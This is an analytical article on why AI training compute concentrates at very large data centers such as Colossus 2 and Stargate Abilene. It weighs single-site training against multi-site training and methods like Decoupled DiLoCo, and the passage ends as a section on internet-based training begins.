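# The physical concentration of AI training compute: agglomeration or economies of scale?

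## How concentrated AI training compute is, and three possible explanations

Training compute is the computing power that companies use to produce AI models. A growing amount of it is in very large data centers. The largest in late November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, whose computers could draw 1,246 megawatts (MW), according to the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI. The city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

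Many people explain this size by a technical requirement that a developer supposedly has to put its chips in one place to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time). Economists know other reasons why an industry's plants grow large or gather in a few regions, and some have nothing to do with how the machines communicate. Companies would respond differently to better long-distance links, or to electricity running out in the favored places, depending on which reason holds.

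### How a training run works

A large language model consists mainly of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions, and training adjusts them step by step. In each step, the chips process a batch of data, such as several million words of text, and measure how far off the model's predictions are. They compute the gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the error. The chips combine their results, and the software updates the model. A training run repeats this with new batches up to millions of times, over weeks or months.

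A frontier model does not fit into the memory of one chip, so developers split it across a group of chips that pass intermediate results to one another many times within each training step. They run many such groups in parallel. Each group has a full copy of the model and computes a gradient from its own share of the batch. Before the update, the groups average their gradients so that all the copies stay identical. This exchange is called synchronization, and in the basic version of the method no group can start the next step until the slowest one has finished.

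How long synchronization takes depends on the network's bandwidth, the amount of data a link carries per second, and its latency, the delay before a signal arrives. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200,000 kilometers a second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses that speed to estimate that a signal takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel the roughly 2,500 kilometers from Texas to New York. Bandwidth can matter far more than latency. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and its gradient takes up two bytes for each, or 2 terabytes in all. A link of 400 gigabits per second takes 40 seconds to carry that gradient once, about three thousand times the delay between Texas and New York. A company can increase bandwidth by leasing more fiber, but the speed of light limits how far it can reduce latency over a given distance.

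Inside a data center, the links between chips are short and plentiful. A standard NVIDIA rack, a cabinet just over two meters tall, holds 72 chips. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in a data center that doesn't run AI.

The usual measure of a training run's size is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The largest known run as of September 2026 was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The unit of hardware capacity is the H100 equivalent (H100e), the peak performance of one NVIDIA H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic and about twice that in the less precise 8-bit arithmetic that Epoch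 AI uses for its counts. Google's TPUv7 chip, for example, equals about 2.3 H100e in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

Peak performance is a specification on paper. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and utilization, the share of the peak that a training run actually uses, is often 30% to 40%. The length of a run follows from these quantities:

time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization)

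Grok 4 was trained on roughly 100,000 H100e. At a peak of 10^15 operations a second each and 35% utilization, its 5×10^26 operations would take about 165 days, or half that if all the work were in 8-bit arithmetic. The placement of chips matters because it can affect how quickly they synchronize. If slow synchronization halved utilization, the developer would lose as much computing power as if it had lost half its chips.

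### The growth of the largest sites

Epoch AI defines a site as a building, or a group of buildings generally less than 10 kilometers apart, that share a hardware owner or operator. In September 2024 the largest site was Colossus 1, the older of the two Memphis sites, with about 100,000 H100e. Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, reached 300,000 H100e in June 2025. Over the following year, the lead alternated among New Carlisle, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio.

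Epoch AI calculated in June 2026, from ten such records, that the maximum doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3 times a year. Colossus 2 has kept to that pace. It had an estimated 1,112,000 H100e by the middle of June and 1,475,000 by late November 2026, almost fifteen times the figure for Colossus 1 about 27 months earlier. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) had found a doubling every nine months. Growth may have sped up since then, but ten data points are too few to tell. When Epoch AI randomly varied its estimates within their likely errors, the fitted rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, which includes a nine-month doubling.

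Power has grown more slowly, because newer chips do more computing per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for a site's IT power (the electrical capacity of its computing hardware, excluding cooling) has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

| Site (late November 2026) | Owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) | Share of all tracked IT power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 7.9% |
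| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 6.6% |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 5.2% |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 4.3% |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 4.1% |

The ranking changes quickly. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* still ranked New Carlisle first and Colossus 2 second, at 946 MW. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists New Carlisle at 910 MW until October 19 and Abilene at 618 MW until November 1. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin has the largest planned final capacity, at 2,263 MW in 2028.

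All these figures are estimates. Epoch AI's researchers count cooling units on satellite images, read building and air-quality permits, and work out how much computing hardware the equipment could cool. Where a company has disclosed its chips, they multiply the number of chips by the power that each one's server draws, which is more reliable. Epoch AI's *Methodology* says that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That range is 890 to 1,740 MW for Colossus 2 and 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle, so either could be the larger site by power, although chip disclosures make the Colossus 2 figure more reliable than most. For the compute of record-holding sites, Epoch AI gives a narrower factor of 1.3. Its estimates for Prometheus show how much the figures can change. The June series put the site at 760,000 H100e in May, but a November version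 of the ranking left it out of a top five whose smallest site had 637,000. Later that month it was back in the ranking, at 770,000.

The size of a site also doesn't show how large any training run there is. A site's owner can divide it among customers or use part of it for inference, which means running finished models for the public. Colossus 2, for example, has three users, which are SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding tool Cursor. Site capacity is best treated as an upper limit on the compute one training run could use without drawing on other sites.

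### How dispersed compute is overall

Even the largest sites each have a small share of the total. The 99 sites Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026 had 15.7 gigawatts (GW) of IT power. Colossus 2 had about 8% of that, and the top five sites together had about 28%. The other 94 averaged 120 MW, a tenth the size of Colossus 2.

The true shares are lower still, since the database leaves out much of the world's hardware. On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covers 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%. Most of the missing capacity is probably in smaller sites, because the researchers look for the largest sites first and have trouble finding those under 100 MW. If compute is roughly proportional to power, the largest site in the world holds about 4% of global capacity.

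It is hard to tell whether that share is rising. The database had 13 sites in November 2025, all of them large, and has since grown to 99. Much of that growth came from finding more sites as well as from new construction, so shares from different dates aren't comparable. Growth rates are a better guide. An estimate listed in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggests that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, compared with 3.3 times for the largest site. The largest site may be growing faster than the rest, but the difference is within the margin of error for the site trend.

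The leading developers, too, use far more compute than any one site contains. OpenAI had access to about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while the world's largest site held about 470,000. Even at the low end of the estimate, 1.25 million, OpenAI must have used several sites at once. Its Stargate building program alone covered seven US sites in April 2026.

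This does not show that OpenAI spreads its training runs across sites. About half of its compute in 2025 served inference, and Epoch AI had earlier found that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final runs that produced its models. A company can have hardware across a continent and still carry out each final run at one site. Public data rarely show whether it does, because cloud companies and their customers often keep secret how much of a data center each company uses.

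### One large site and many neighboring sites

Concentration at one site differs from the clustering of many sites in one region. Of the 99 tracked sites, Texas has 15, Ohio and Virginia have 7 each, and Nebraska and Iowa have 4 each. These counts don't measure capacity. Tennessee, for example, has the largest site but is not among these five states.

A state is also a crude unit. Abilene and Goodnight, a site under construction near Claude in northern Texas, are more than 300 kilometers apart, but the count treats them like two sites across the road from each other. Data centers are clustered much more tightly in New Albany, Ohio. Epoch AI says that its researchers, while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in a business park there, found Amazon and Microsoft data centers nearby. These count as separate sites however close they are, because a site must have a common owner or operator.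 A list of the largest sites would therefore include a single giant campus but omit a district of rival data centers with the same number of chips on the same amount of land.

Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. But a large owner does not have to build large sites. Google has more than a dozen sites in the database, from Oregon to Ohio, and none is in the top five.

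### Three explanations

A firm has *economies of scale* when its cost per unit falls, or its output per unit of input rises, as its own plant grows. A brewery that doubles the volume of a tank needs less than twice the steel, whether or not there is another brewery in town. The belief that frontier training needs its chips in one place is a claim about economies of scale, because it implies that the same chips produce more when they are all at one site. A single site also brings simpler savings, such as needing regulatory approval once instead of five times.

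*Agglomeration economies* are gains that a firm of any size gets from being near other firms and workers. A small film producer in Los Angeles can hire a camera crew for a single week because other producers in the city hire the crew for the rest of the year. The producer would lose this benefit if it moved to a remote town, even if it took its whole studio along.

*Natural advantage* is a feature of a place that draws many firms there independently. Ski resorts cluster in the same mountains because of the snow, and each would have been built there without the others. For data centers, the feature could be cheap natural gas or spare capacity on the electrical grid.

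The three explanations predict different behavior. If economies of scale are the cause, a firm should build a few large plants and care little about who its neighbors are. If agglomeration economies are the cause, even small firms should pay more for land or power to be near other firms. If natural advantage is the cause, firms should follow the resource and go elsewhere once it runs short, and neighbors are mostly competitors for the same gas and grid connection. Several of these forces can act on one site. The count of fifteen sites in Texas is compatible with both agglomeration and natural advantage, so telling them apart takes evidence on what firms pay, whom they hire and what they share.

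## The case for training at one giant site

The technical argument for a single site is about how often the chips in a training run must exchange data and how much they send each time. Both depend on how the developer divides the work among the chips. Three methods are common, and a frontier run usually combines them.

### Three ways to divide a training run

A language model is a stack of layers. For every token (a word or piece of a word), each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by large matrices of parameters and passes a new list to the next layer. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters in 120 layers, and each list contains 26,000 two-byte numbers. Rough figures for this model show how much the three methods differ.

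*Tensor parallelism* splits individual matrix multiplications across chips. Each chip holds a slice of every matrix in a layer and computes part of the result, and the chips must add up their parts before the calculation can continue. This normally happens four times per layer, twice while the model makes its predictions and twice while the software computes the gradient. Suppose each layer is split across the 72 chips in a standard NVIDIA rack, each 2.5 times as fast as an H100. At 35% utilization, a chip spends less than a microsecond on each token in each layer and has to send about 400 kilobytes in that time, or roughly 500 gigabytes a second. A chip can send about 900 gigabytes a second to the others in its rack, but its connection to the rest of the data center usually carries only 50 to 100. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a rack.

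More bandwidth would not make it work over long distances, because signals would take just as long to travel. Each pass through the model requires 480 of these exchanges, one after another. If half of the chips were 1,000 kilometers away, each exchange would take at least 5 milliseconds, so the chips would wait at least 2.4 seconds on every pass.

*Pipeline parallelism* splits the model by layers. With ten racks, the first could hold layers 1 to 12, the second layers 13 to 24, and so on. Each rack sends the next a single list of numbers per token, and later receives a list of the same size when the gradient calculation runs back through the layers in reverse. In the example, this traffic is about 5 gigabytes a second for the whole rack, a hundredth of what one chip sends under tensor parallelism.

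The drawback is idle time, because the tenth rack can't start until the first nine have finished with the first piece of work. Developers reduce the wait by cutting the batch into small portions that follow one another through the racks. With *p* stages and *m* portions, the idle share is (*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1). Ten stages are idle 47% of the time with 10 portions and 9% with 90. But more portions require a larger batch, and there are limits to how large a useful batch can be.

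*Data parallelism* splits the batch among groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model. The groups only need to synchronize their gradients once per step. That exchange is large, at 2 terabytes in the example, but so infrequent that data parallelism is the natural method to use between distant buildings.

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) adds expert parallelism as a fourth method. Some models send each token through only a few of many specialized parts, called experts, and the developer can put the experts on different chips. Tokens must then move between chips at many layers, so this method also works best over short, fast links.

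### Why a run needs many steps in sequence

Synchronization would hardly slow training if it were rare. A developer could try to make it rare by using enormous batches, so that the run needed only a few steps. The *critical batch size* is roughly the size beyond which larger batches do little to reduce the number of steps.

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training data. A larger batch gives a less noisy estimate, as a larger poll does, and the model can take a longer step in that direction. Once the estimate is already good, more data barely improves it. A standard approximation for reaching a given level of performance with batch size *B* is:

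steps = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch ÷ *B*)

data = minimum data × (1 + *B* ÷ critical batch)

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum data. A batch ten times larger cuts the number of steps by 45% but requires 5.5 times as much data, and therefore computation. The steps must also happen in order, because each gradient is valid only for the parameters that the previous step produced.

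Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a run of 5×10^26 operations, the size of Grok 4's, would train the trillion-parameter model on about 83 trillion tokens. With batches of 20 million tokens, the run needs about 4.2 million steps. 100,000 H100e would finish it in 165 days, which is 3.4 seconds per step.

Inside one data center, the 720 chips that together hold a copy of the model each exchange only their own share of the gradient, about 3 gigabytes, over their own connections, which takes about a tenth of a second. Over a single 400-gigabit link between two sites, the exchange takes 40 seconds, and chips that had to wait for it would compute only 8% of the time. The company would need about twelve such links to make the exchange as short as the training step.

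Adding chips makes the problem harder. If a developer uses ten times as many chips with the same batch size, each step shrinks to a third of a second, while the gradient stays the same size. However, the critical batch size tends to grow as the model improves during training, so a long run can use larger batches toward the end.

Even a single data center eventually runs into these limits. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* models them for H100-era hardware and methods, and finds that utilization starts to fall in runs above 10^28 operations. Runs above about 10^31 operations are infeasible because of a "latency wall". Much larger batches, or far more bandwidth together with a tenfold cut in latency, would raise both thresholds by orders of magnitude. The lower threshold is 20 times the compute used to train Grok 4, a increase that would take less than two years at the historical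 growth rate of fivefold a year. One building can therefore easily handle runs of today's size, but a developer that wants to grow twentyfold can tolerate little added delay from slow links between cities.

### Practical advantages of a single site

A single site is also simpler to run. When all groups of chips wait for the slowest, one broken link between two cities can leave the chips in both idle. Epoch AI mentions these extra points of failure as a reason to train in one place. But a power cut at a single site stops all training, while a developer with two sites could continue more slowly at the other.

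Using one site also simplifies construction and maintenance. About 3,000 people were working at Stargate Abilene in July 2025. On a large campus, a crew that has finished one building can start on the next, and the same technicians can later replace failed chips in all of them. Five distant sites would each have to recruit their own workers and get their own permits.

A single site also gives a developer more choice of future training methods. This matters because a data center lasts longer than most training methods. Chips at one site can run methods that exchange data constantly as well as methods that synchronize rarely, while a company with chips spread over distant sites can use only the second kind across all of them. Nobody knows whether the next important method will communicate more, so the value of this flexibility is hard to estimate, but a developer spending tens of billions of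 dollars has reason to want it.

In late 2025, Epoch AI guessed that training at a single site would remain the norm for the next two years, though its researchers called this "far from clear". The main advantage they saw in spreading training across several sites was that a company could use spare power wherever it found it.

### How power decides the location

The location of a giant site depends mostly on electricity, and none of these arguments favors one place over another. Being near users matters little, because a model takes about 10 seconds to write a 1,000-word answer, almost a thousand times as long as a signal takes to travel from Texas to New York. Training data can also come from anywhere. But a company can't easily bring a gigawatt of power to a site, and Epoch AI finds that US companies plan their largest sites in states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and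 less regulation.

#### Memphis

xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus 1 in a reported 122 days, after hearing that the job would take two years. To get electricity quickly, the company has relied on gas turbines, and Epoch AI says it may have installed some before it had permits.

That question is now in court over Colossus 2, whose turbines stand in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line from Memphis. According to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026), the civil rights organization NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act in April 2026. The NAACP alleges that the companies installed turbines without permits between August and December 2025. By April there were at least 27, with a capacity of at least 495 MW. The NAACP estimates that the turbines could release around 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The Act's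 major permitting requirements begin at 100 tons of pollutants a year.

xAI answers that it relied on Mississippi's environmental regulator, which told it in July 2025 that the turbines were exempt. The regulator considered them mobile, because they sat on trailers, and temporary, because each would stay for less than 12 months. On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that the regulator's opinion does not bind the court. Eleven days earlier, the court had also rejected an attempt by the US Justice Department to end the lawsuit. The case therefore continues, and the NAACP is asking for pollution controls and for penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

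Meanwhile, the site has kept growing. Cooling and other equipment typically add 20% to 50% to a site's IT power, which would put all of Colossus 2 at about 1,500 to 1,900 MW. The turbines counted in April could supply a quarter to a third of that, so xAI must have other sources. The dispute also shows a weakness of training at a single site. Getting one permit is less work than getting five, but an order against this one power plant could affect the largest AI data center in the world.

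#### Abilene

Stargate Abilene occupies 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers) in Texas. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. The developer Crusoe began constructing the first two buildings in September 2024 and announced 12 months later that they were operating, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its Competitors'*.

The plan was to start with on-site gas generators and connect to the grid later for more power. This avoids the long queue for a grid connection, though Epoch AI expects it to raise costs. At least three of the seven US Stargate sites are planned to have their own gas plants.

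The later buildings took longer than outside observers expected. Epoch AI had estimated that the site would reach 600 MW on April 1, 2026, but a post by Oracle implied that only 200 MW was running on April 22. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI pushed its estimate for reaching 600 MW to late May, and its estimate for opening the last two buildings from July to November.

By late November 2026, Abilene had 824 MW and 1.02 million H100e. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion, or about $31,000 per H100e. If the owners wrote that sum off evenly over five years, each month the finished site stood without power would cost them about $520 million. This helps explain why a company would pay extra for gas turbines, or risk a lawsuit over them, instead of waiting for a grid connection.

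### How much of a site one training run needs

The communication argument explains the size of these sites only if single training runs come close to filling them. Anthropic has given strong reason to doubt that they do. On December 4, 2026, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes him as adding that many "used considerably less". The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practices tasks and learns from the results.

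The earlier formula for a run's length also gives the number of chips it needs. At 10^15 operations a second per H100e and 35% utilization, a run of 10^26 operations needs about 37,000 H100e to finish in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). That is 2.5% of Colossus 2, or about 31 MW of its IT power, which is less than many ordinary data centers have. The run would need half as many chips if they worked in 8-bit arithmetic.

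In theory, the whole of Colossus 2 would finish the run in just over two days. In practice, the critical batch size would limit the speed. For the trillion-parameter model, with batches of 20 million tokens, each step would last less than a quarter of a second, and the chips would have trouble synchronizing that often.

Defenders of the giant site can point out that "most" allows for some larger runs. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the line. *My picture of the present in AI* had estimated that Mythos took about 10^27 operations. Nesov guesses that the model whose training Anthropic has postponed to January 2027 will take 1.5×10^27, which would occupy 37% of Colossus 2 for 90 days. These are outsiders' guesses, and outsiders have tended to guess too high. Nesov, for example, had expected a frontier model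 of 2027 to take 6×10^27.

Other developers may also need more compute than Anthropic. Grok 4 took five times Kaplan's figure. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company can't see its rivals' data but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026).

A company can also use a giant site for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand is split about equally between training, experiments and serving users. Spending figures suggest that final training runs can be a very small part of a company's compute use. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $160 million. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion in the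 third quarter of 2026 alone. This other work explains how a company can keep a million chips busy, but it does little to support the technical case for one site, because most of it doesn't require the chips to be in the same place. A company can serve users from many sites and run separate experiments at separate sites.

The better reply is that companies are building for future runs. *Scaling Intelligence*, Epoch AI's white paper with the electricity research institute EPRI, forecast that the power drawn by the largest runs would grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year, from just over 100 MW at the time to between 4 and 16 GW in 2030. Training compute was growing faster, at four- to fivefold a year, but more efficient chips and longer runs offset part of this growth. The efficiency of leading chips was improving by 40% a year. Epoch AI also expected runs to lengthen by 10% to 20% a year, and a run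 that lasts twice as long needs half the power for the same compute.

Epoch AI expected the largest training run of late 2027 to need about 2.5 million H100e, 1.7 times what Colossus 2 had in late November 2026. If the largest site keeps growing at its recent rate of 3.3 times a year, it will have almost 5 million by then, almost twice what the run would need.

Both forecasts assume that training compute keeps growing at its old pace, which there is some public evidence to doubt. If the largest run had grown fivefold a year since the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, it would have passed 3×10^27 operations by September 2026, but Grok 4's was still the largest known run. Developers keep most of their figures secret, so a larger run may have gone unnoticed. But Kaplan's statement shows that a company can stay at the frontier with runs far below the trend.

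If the forecasts are right, they support using a single site for a 4 GW training run but not for a 16 GW one. A 4 GW run would need more than three times the IT power of Colossus 2, which the multi-gigawatt sites that companies have announced could supply. A 16 GW run would need slightly more power than all 99 sites in Epoch AI's database had combined in late November 2026. No planned site comes close to that, and Epoch AI has worked out a 10 GW design that connects many sites instead.

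## The case that training can be spread over distant sites

A company that can't get 10 GW of power in one place may still find a few hundred megawatts in each of many places. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025) outlines a training run powered this way, assuming the NVIDIA racks of that time. The run would take 5×10^28 operations, 100 times as many as Grok 4's training run.

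### A 10-gigawatt run at 23 sites

Many gas power plants in the US run mainly when demand peaks. The Rock Springs plant in Maryland, for example, produces about 2% of the electricity it could in a year, which leaves almost 800 MW to spare. Epoch AI found 22 more plants in the eastern US with at least 300 MW each, for a total of 10 GW. The design places a data center near each plant and connects the 23 sites through a 4,800-kilometer ring of optical fiber. Epoch AI doesn't expect these particular plants to be available, but takes them as a sign that the region has enough power.

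Ten gigawatts would power and cool about 51,000 racks of 72 chips each. Together, the chips could perform almost 2×10^22 8-bit operations a second at peak. That is equivalent to about 9 million H100s, or six times the capacity of Colossus 2. At 30% utilization, they would finish the training run in about 100 days.

The sites would use data parallelism, so they would only need to synchronize once per step. Epoch AI allowed 5% of the computing time for synchronization, so a run with 100 days of computing would take at most 105 days, even if every chip sat idle during each exchange.

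The model has 72 trillion parameters, of which it uses 4 trillion for any one token, and it learns from 2,000 trillion tokens. Epoch AI put the critical batch size at 1.1 billion tokens. These figures set the time limit:

updates = 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion tokens per batch ≈ 1.8 million

time per update = 100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

allowance = 5% × 4.8 seconds ≈ 0.24 seconds

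To synchronize, the sites divide the gradient into 23 pieces and pass them around the ring in both directions. Each site adds its own numbers to a piece before sending it on, and the finished sums then travel to all the sites. Each link carries about one full gradient in each direction, however many sites there are. At two bytes per parameter, that is 1.15 petabits (a petabit is 10^15 bits). Epoch AI chose links of 6 petabits per second:

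signal delay = 4,800 km × 5 microseconds per km = 24 milliseconds

transfer time = 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second ≈ 190 milliseconds

The total is about 220 milliseconds, which is within the allowance. Switches at the 23 sites would add less than a millisecond.

### Bandwidth, distance and cost

Six petabits per second is an enormous bandwidth. MAREA, a cable under the Atlantic, carries 200 terabits per second, a thirtieth as much. Repeating the calculation with other links shows how much more bandwidth matters than distance in this design:

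| Ring length | Bandwidth | Signal delay | Transfer time | Added to the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,800 km | 6 petabits/s | 0.02 s | 0.19 s | 5% |
| 40,000 km | 6 petabits/s | 0.20 s | 0.19 s | 8% |
| 4,800 km | 200 terabits/s | 0.02 s | 5.8 s | 120% |

A ring as long as the equator would add eight days to the run. Links with the capacity of MAREA would make the run more than twice as long, with signal delay taking up less than half a percent of each exchange. In practice, chips can send the first parts of the gradient while still computing the rest. But the transfer takes 5.8 seconds and the step only 4.8, so even perfect overlap would leave the run about 20% longer.

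A company can solve this problem for a small fraction of what the data centers cost. Epoch AI estimates that laying the fiber would cost about $290 million, mostly for digging, and that switches would cost another $120 million. The total of $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to construct the data centers, which excludes another $150 billion for the racks. The estimate leaves out the transceivers that turn electrical signals into light and back. The ring would need about 350,000 of them. If each cost $10,000, they would add $3.5 billion, which is much more than the rest of the network but about 4% of the construction cost.

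The assumed batch size is a more serious weakness. Epoch AI extrapolated its 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller runs, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. With batches of that size, each step would last 0.27 seconds, and synchronization would add about 80% to the length of the run. More bandwidth wouldn't fully solve this, because the signal delay alone would take up 9% of each step. The conclusion that distance hardly matters therefore depends on very large batches being useful for very large runs.

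On the other hand, the design assumes that the whole run consists of learning to predict text, which Epoch AI chose as the hardest case. Much of the compute in a real run would probably go to reinforcement learning and to generating training data, which are easier to divide among sites.

### What companies have built

Google trained its first Gemini model at several sites and, according to Epoch AI, later split the Gemini 2.5 run across nearby buildings. The research firm SemiAnalysis described three Google sites around Council Bluffs, Iowa, that are about 15 miles apart, with a fourth about 50 miles away. Google was upgrading sites in the region with high-bandwidth fiber.

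Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building, then Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips in several buildings. Li, Golden and colleagues (2026) report in *ScaleAcross Explorer* that only 11.3% of the data traffic traveled between buildings. In 99% of cases the delay between buildings was at most 85 microseconds. Light travels 17 kilometers through fiber in that time, so the buildings must have been close together.

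In 2025, NVIDIA tried a much longer distance, training the 340-billion-parameter model Nemotron-4 across two data centers about 1,000 kilometers apart. The scale was small, though, since the single-site run NVIDIA used for comparison had 3,072 chips.

Microsoft has gone furthest in building a network for this purpose. In November 2025 it announced in *Infinite scale* that it had connected its new Fairwater site in Atlanta to the one in Wisconsin, about 700 miles (1,100 kilometers) away. A signal takes at least 5.5 milliseconds to travel that distance. In *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, Microsoft general manager Alistair Speirs described the system as a network of sites supporting one job.

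Microsoft said it had added more than 120,000 fiber miles in a year. That unit normally counts each strand in a cable separately, so the routes themselves are much shorter. Epoch AI's ring would need about 700,000 fiber miles. Microsoft did not say in either announcement how much data can flow between Wisconsin and Atlanta, but training a model of today's size across the two sites wouldn't need much fiber. At the capacity Epoch AI assumes, one pair of fibers could carry the gradient of a trillion-parameter model in about 0.3 seconds, while each training step on 100,000 H100e takes more than three seconds.

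Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI, which uses Fairwater, has publicly named a model it trained across both sites. They have had little time to train one at full scale, since Microsoft finished its first Wisconsin data center only in June 2026, according to WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026). When Microsoft announced the link, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its cloud business, said of the need to train across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet".

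The two companies' published accounts of their training runs don't settle the matter. Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes a model whose initial training used 8,192 chips at one site. That training took about 7×10^24 operations, a seventieth of Grok 4's total, so Microsoft had little reason to use a second site. Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026) describe the network OpenAI used to train recent frontier models, including a job with 75,000 chips, in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*. They also use a version of the network's addressing system to send data between clusters, but those clusters could be on the same campus.

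### Methods that synchronize rarely

A developer can also reduce the amount of data that sites exchange. In a method called DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, each site starts with the same parameters and trains alone for many steps. The sites then compare where they ended up. With *M* sites, the calculation is:

average change = sum over all sites of (starting parameters − site's final parameters) ÷ *M*

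The software treats this average as if it were a gradient and uses it to update the starting parameters. All the sites then continue training from the updated parameters. The update includes momentum, which carries over part of the earlier changes. The researchers found that this method produced much better models than averaging the parameters.

Synchronizing every 24 steps instead of every step cuts the data sent between sites by a factor of 24. In Epoch AI's 10 GW design, communication over the ring with the capacity of MAREA would then lengthen the training run by 5% instead of 120%.

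The copies drift apart while they train alone, which lowers the model's quality. The original researchers found only a small loss with up to 500 steps between exchanges, but the loss grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), in later experiments, going from one group of chips to eight had the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. For a company with $150 billion worth of racks, a loss of that size would cost far more than extra fiber.

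#### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the original DiLoCo, fast sites still wait for slow ones before each exchange. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removes this wait. It divides the parameters into 24 parts and sends one part at each step while training continues. A central program merges the contributions that have arrived and gives more weight to groups of chips that have processed more data. If a group fails, the others carry on, and the failed group later copies the current state from one of them and rejoins.

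The researchers tested this with eight groups and a model of 5 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. They simulated the failures that 1.2 million chips would have if each broke down once a year on average, which is one failure every 26 seconds overall. The standard method they compared it with could also continue without the failed chips, but it had to pause to reorganize.

| | Standard method | Decoupled DiLoCo |
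|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth needed for eight data centers | 198 gigabits/s | 0.84 gigabits/s |
| Time spent on useful training, with failures | 58% | 88% |
| Average score on text tests, with failures | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Average score on image tests, with failures | 59.4 | 58.6 |

The bandwidth figures come from Douillard's (2026) blog post *Decoupled DiLoCo* and are also simulated. The post gives a lower figure for the standard method's useful time than the paper does, 27% rather than 58%. The 27% matches a version that can't continue without the failed chips, so the paper's 58% is the fairer comparison.

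The test scores suggest that the method reduces quality little, if at all. But the standard method's average on the image tests varied between 58.5 and 59.4 across three levels of failure, even though the level of failure shouldn't affect its quality. With this much noise, the tests could miss a small loss. Douillard and colleagues also found comparable results for models with up to 9 billion parameters, and argue that the method compares better with standard training as models grow.

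Google DeepMind has also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training finished more than 20 times faster than it would have with conventional synchronization. Existing internet connections between data centers can provide that bandwidth, so a company could use spare chips at distant sites without building a new network. In a simulation with a smaller model, quadrupling the number of groups for part of the run cut training time by 38%, compared with 20% for the standard method.

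All these models took far less compute to train than frontier models. Training a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens takes about 3×10^22 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's total. The researchers also used only thousands of real chips and simulated the rest. Their results make it plausible that a frontier run could continue despite a broken link or a slow site, but nobody has publicly shown this at that scale.

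### Training over the internet

In each of these examples, one company owns or at least controls all the sites. In internet-based training, many owners contribute computers to a single run over ordinary connections. The difference matters for regulation as well as engineering, because governments could track a few dozen large data centers much more easily than thousands of small contributors.

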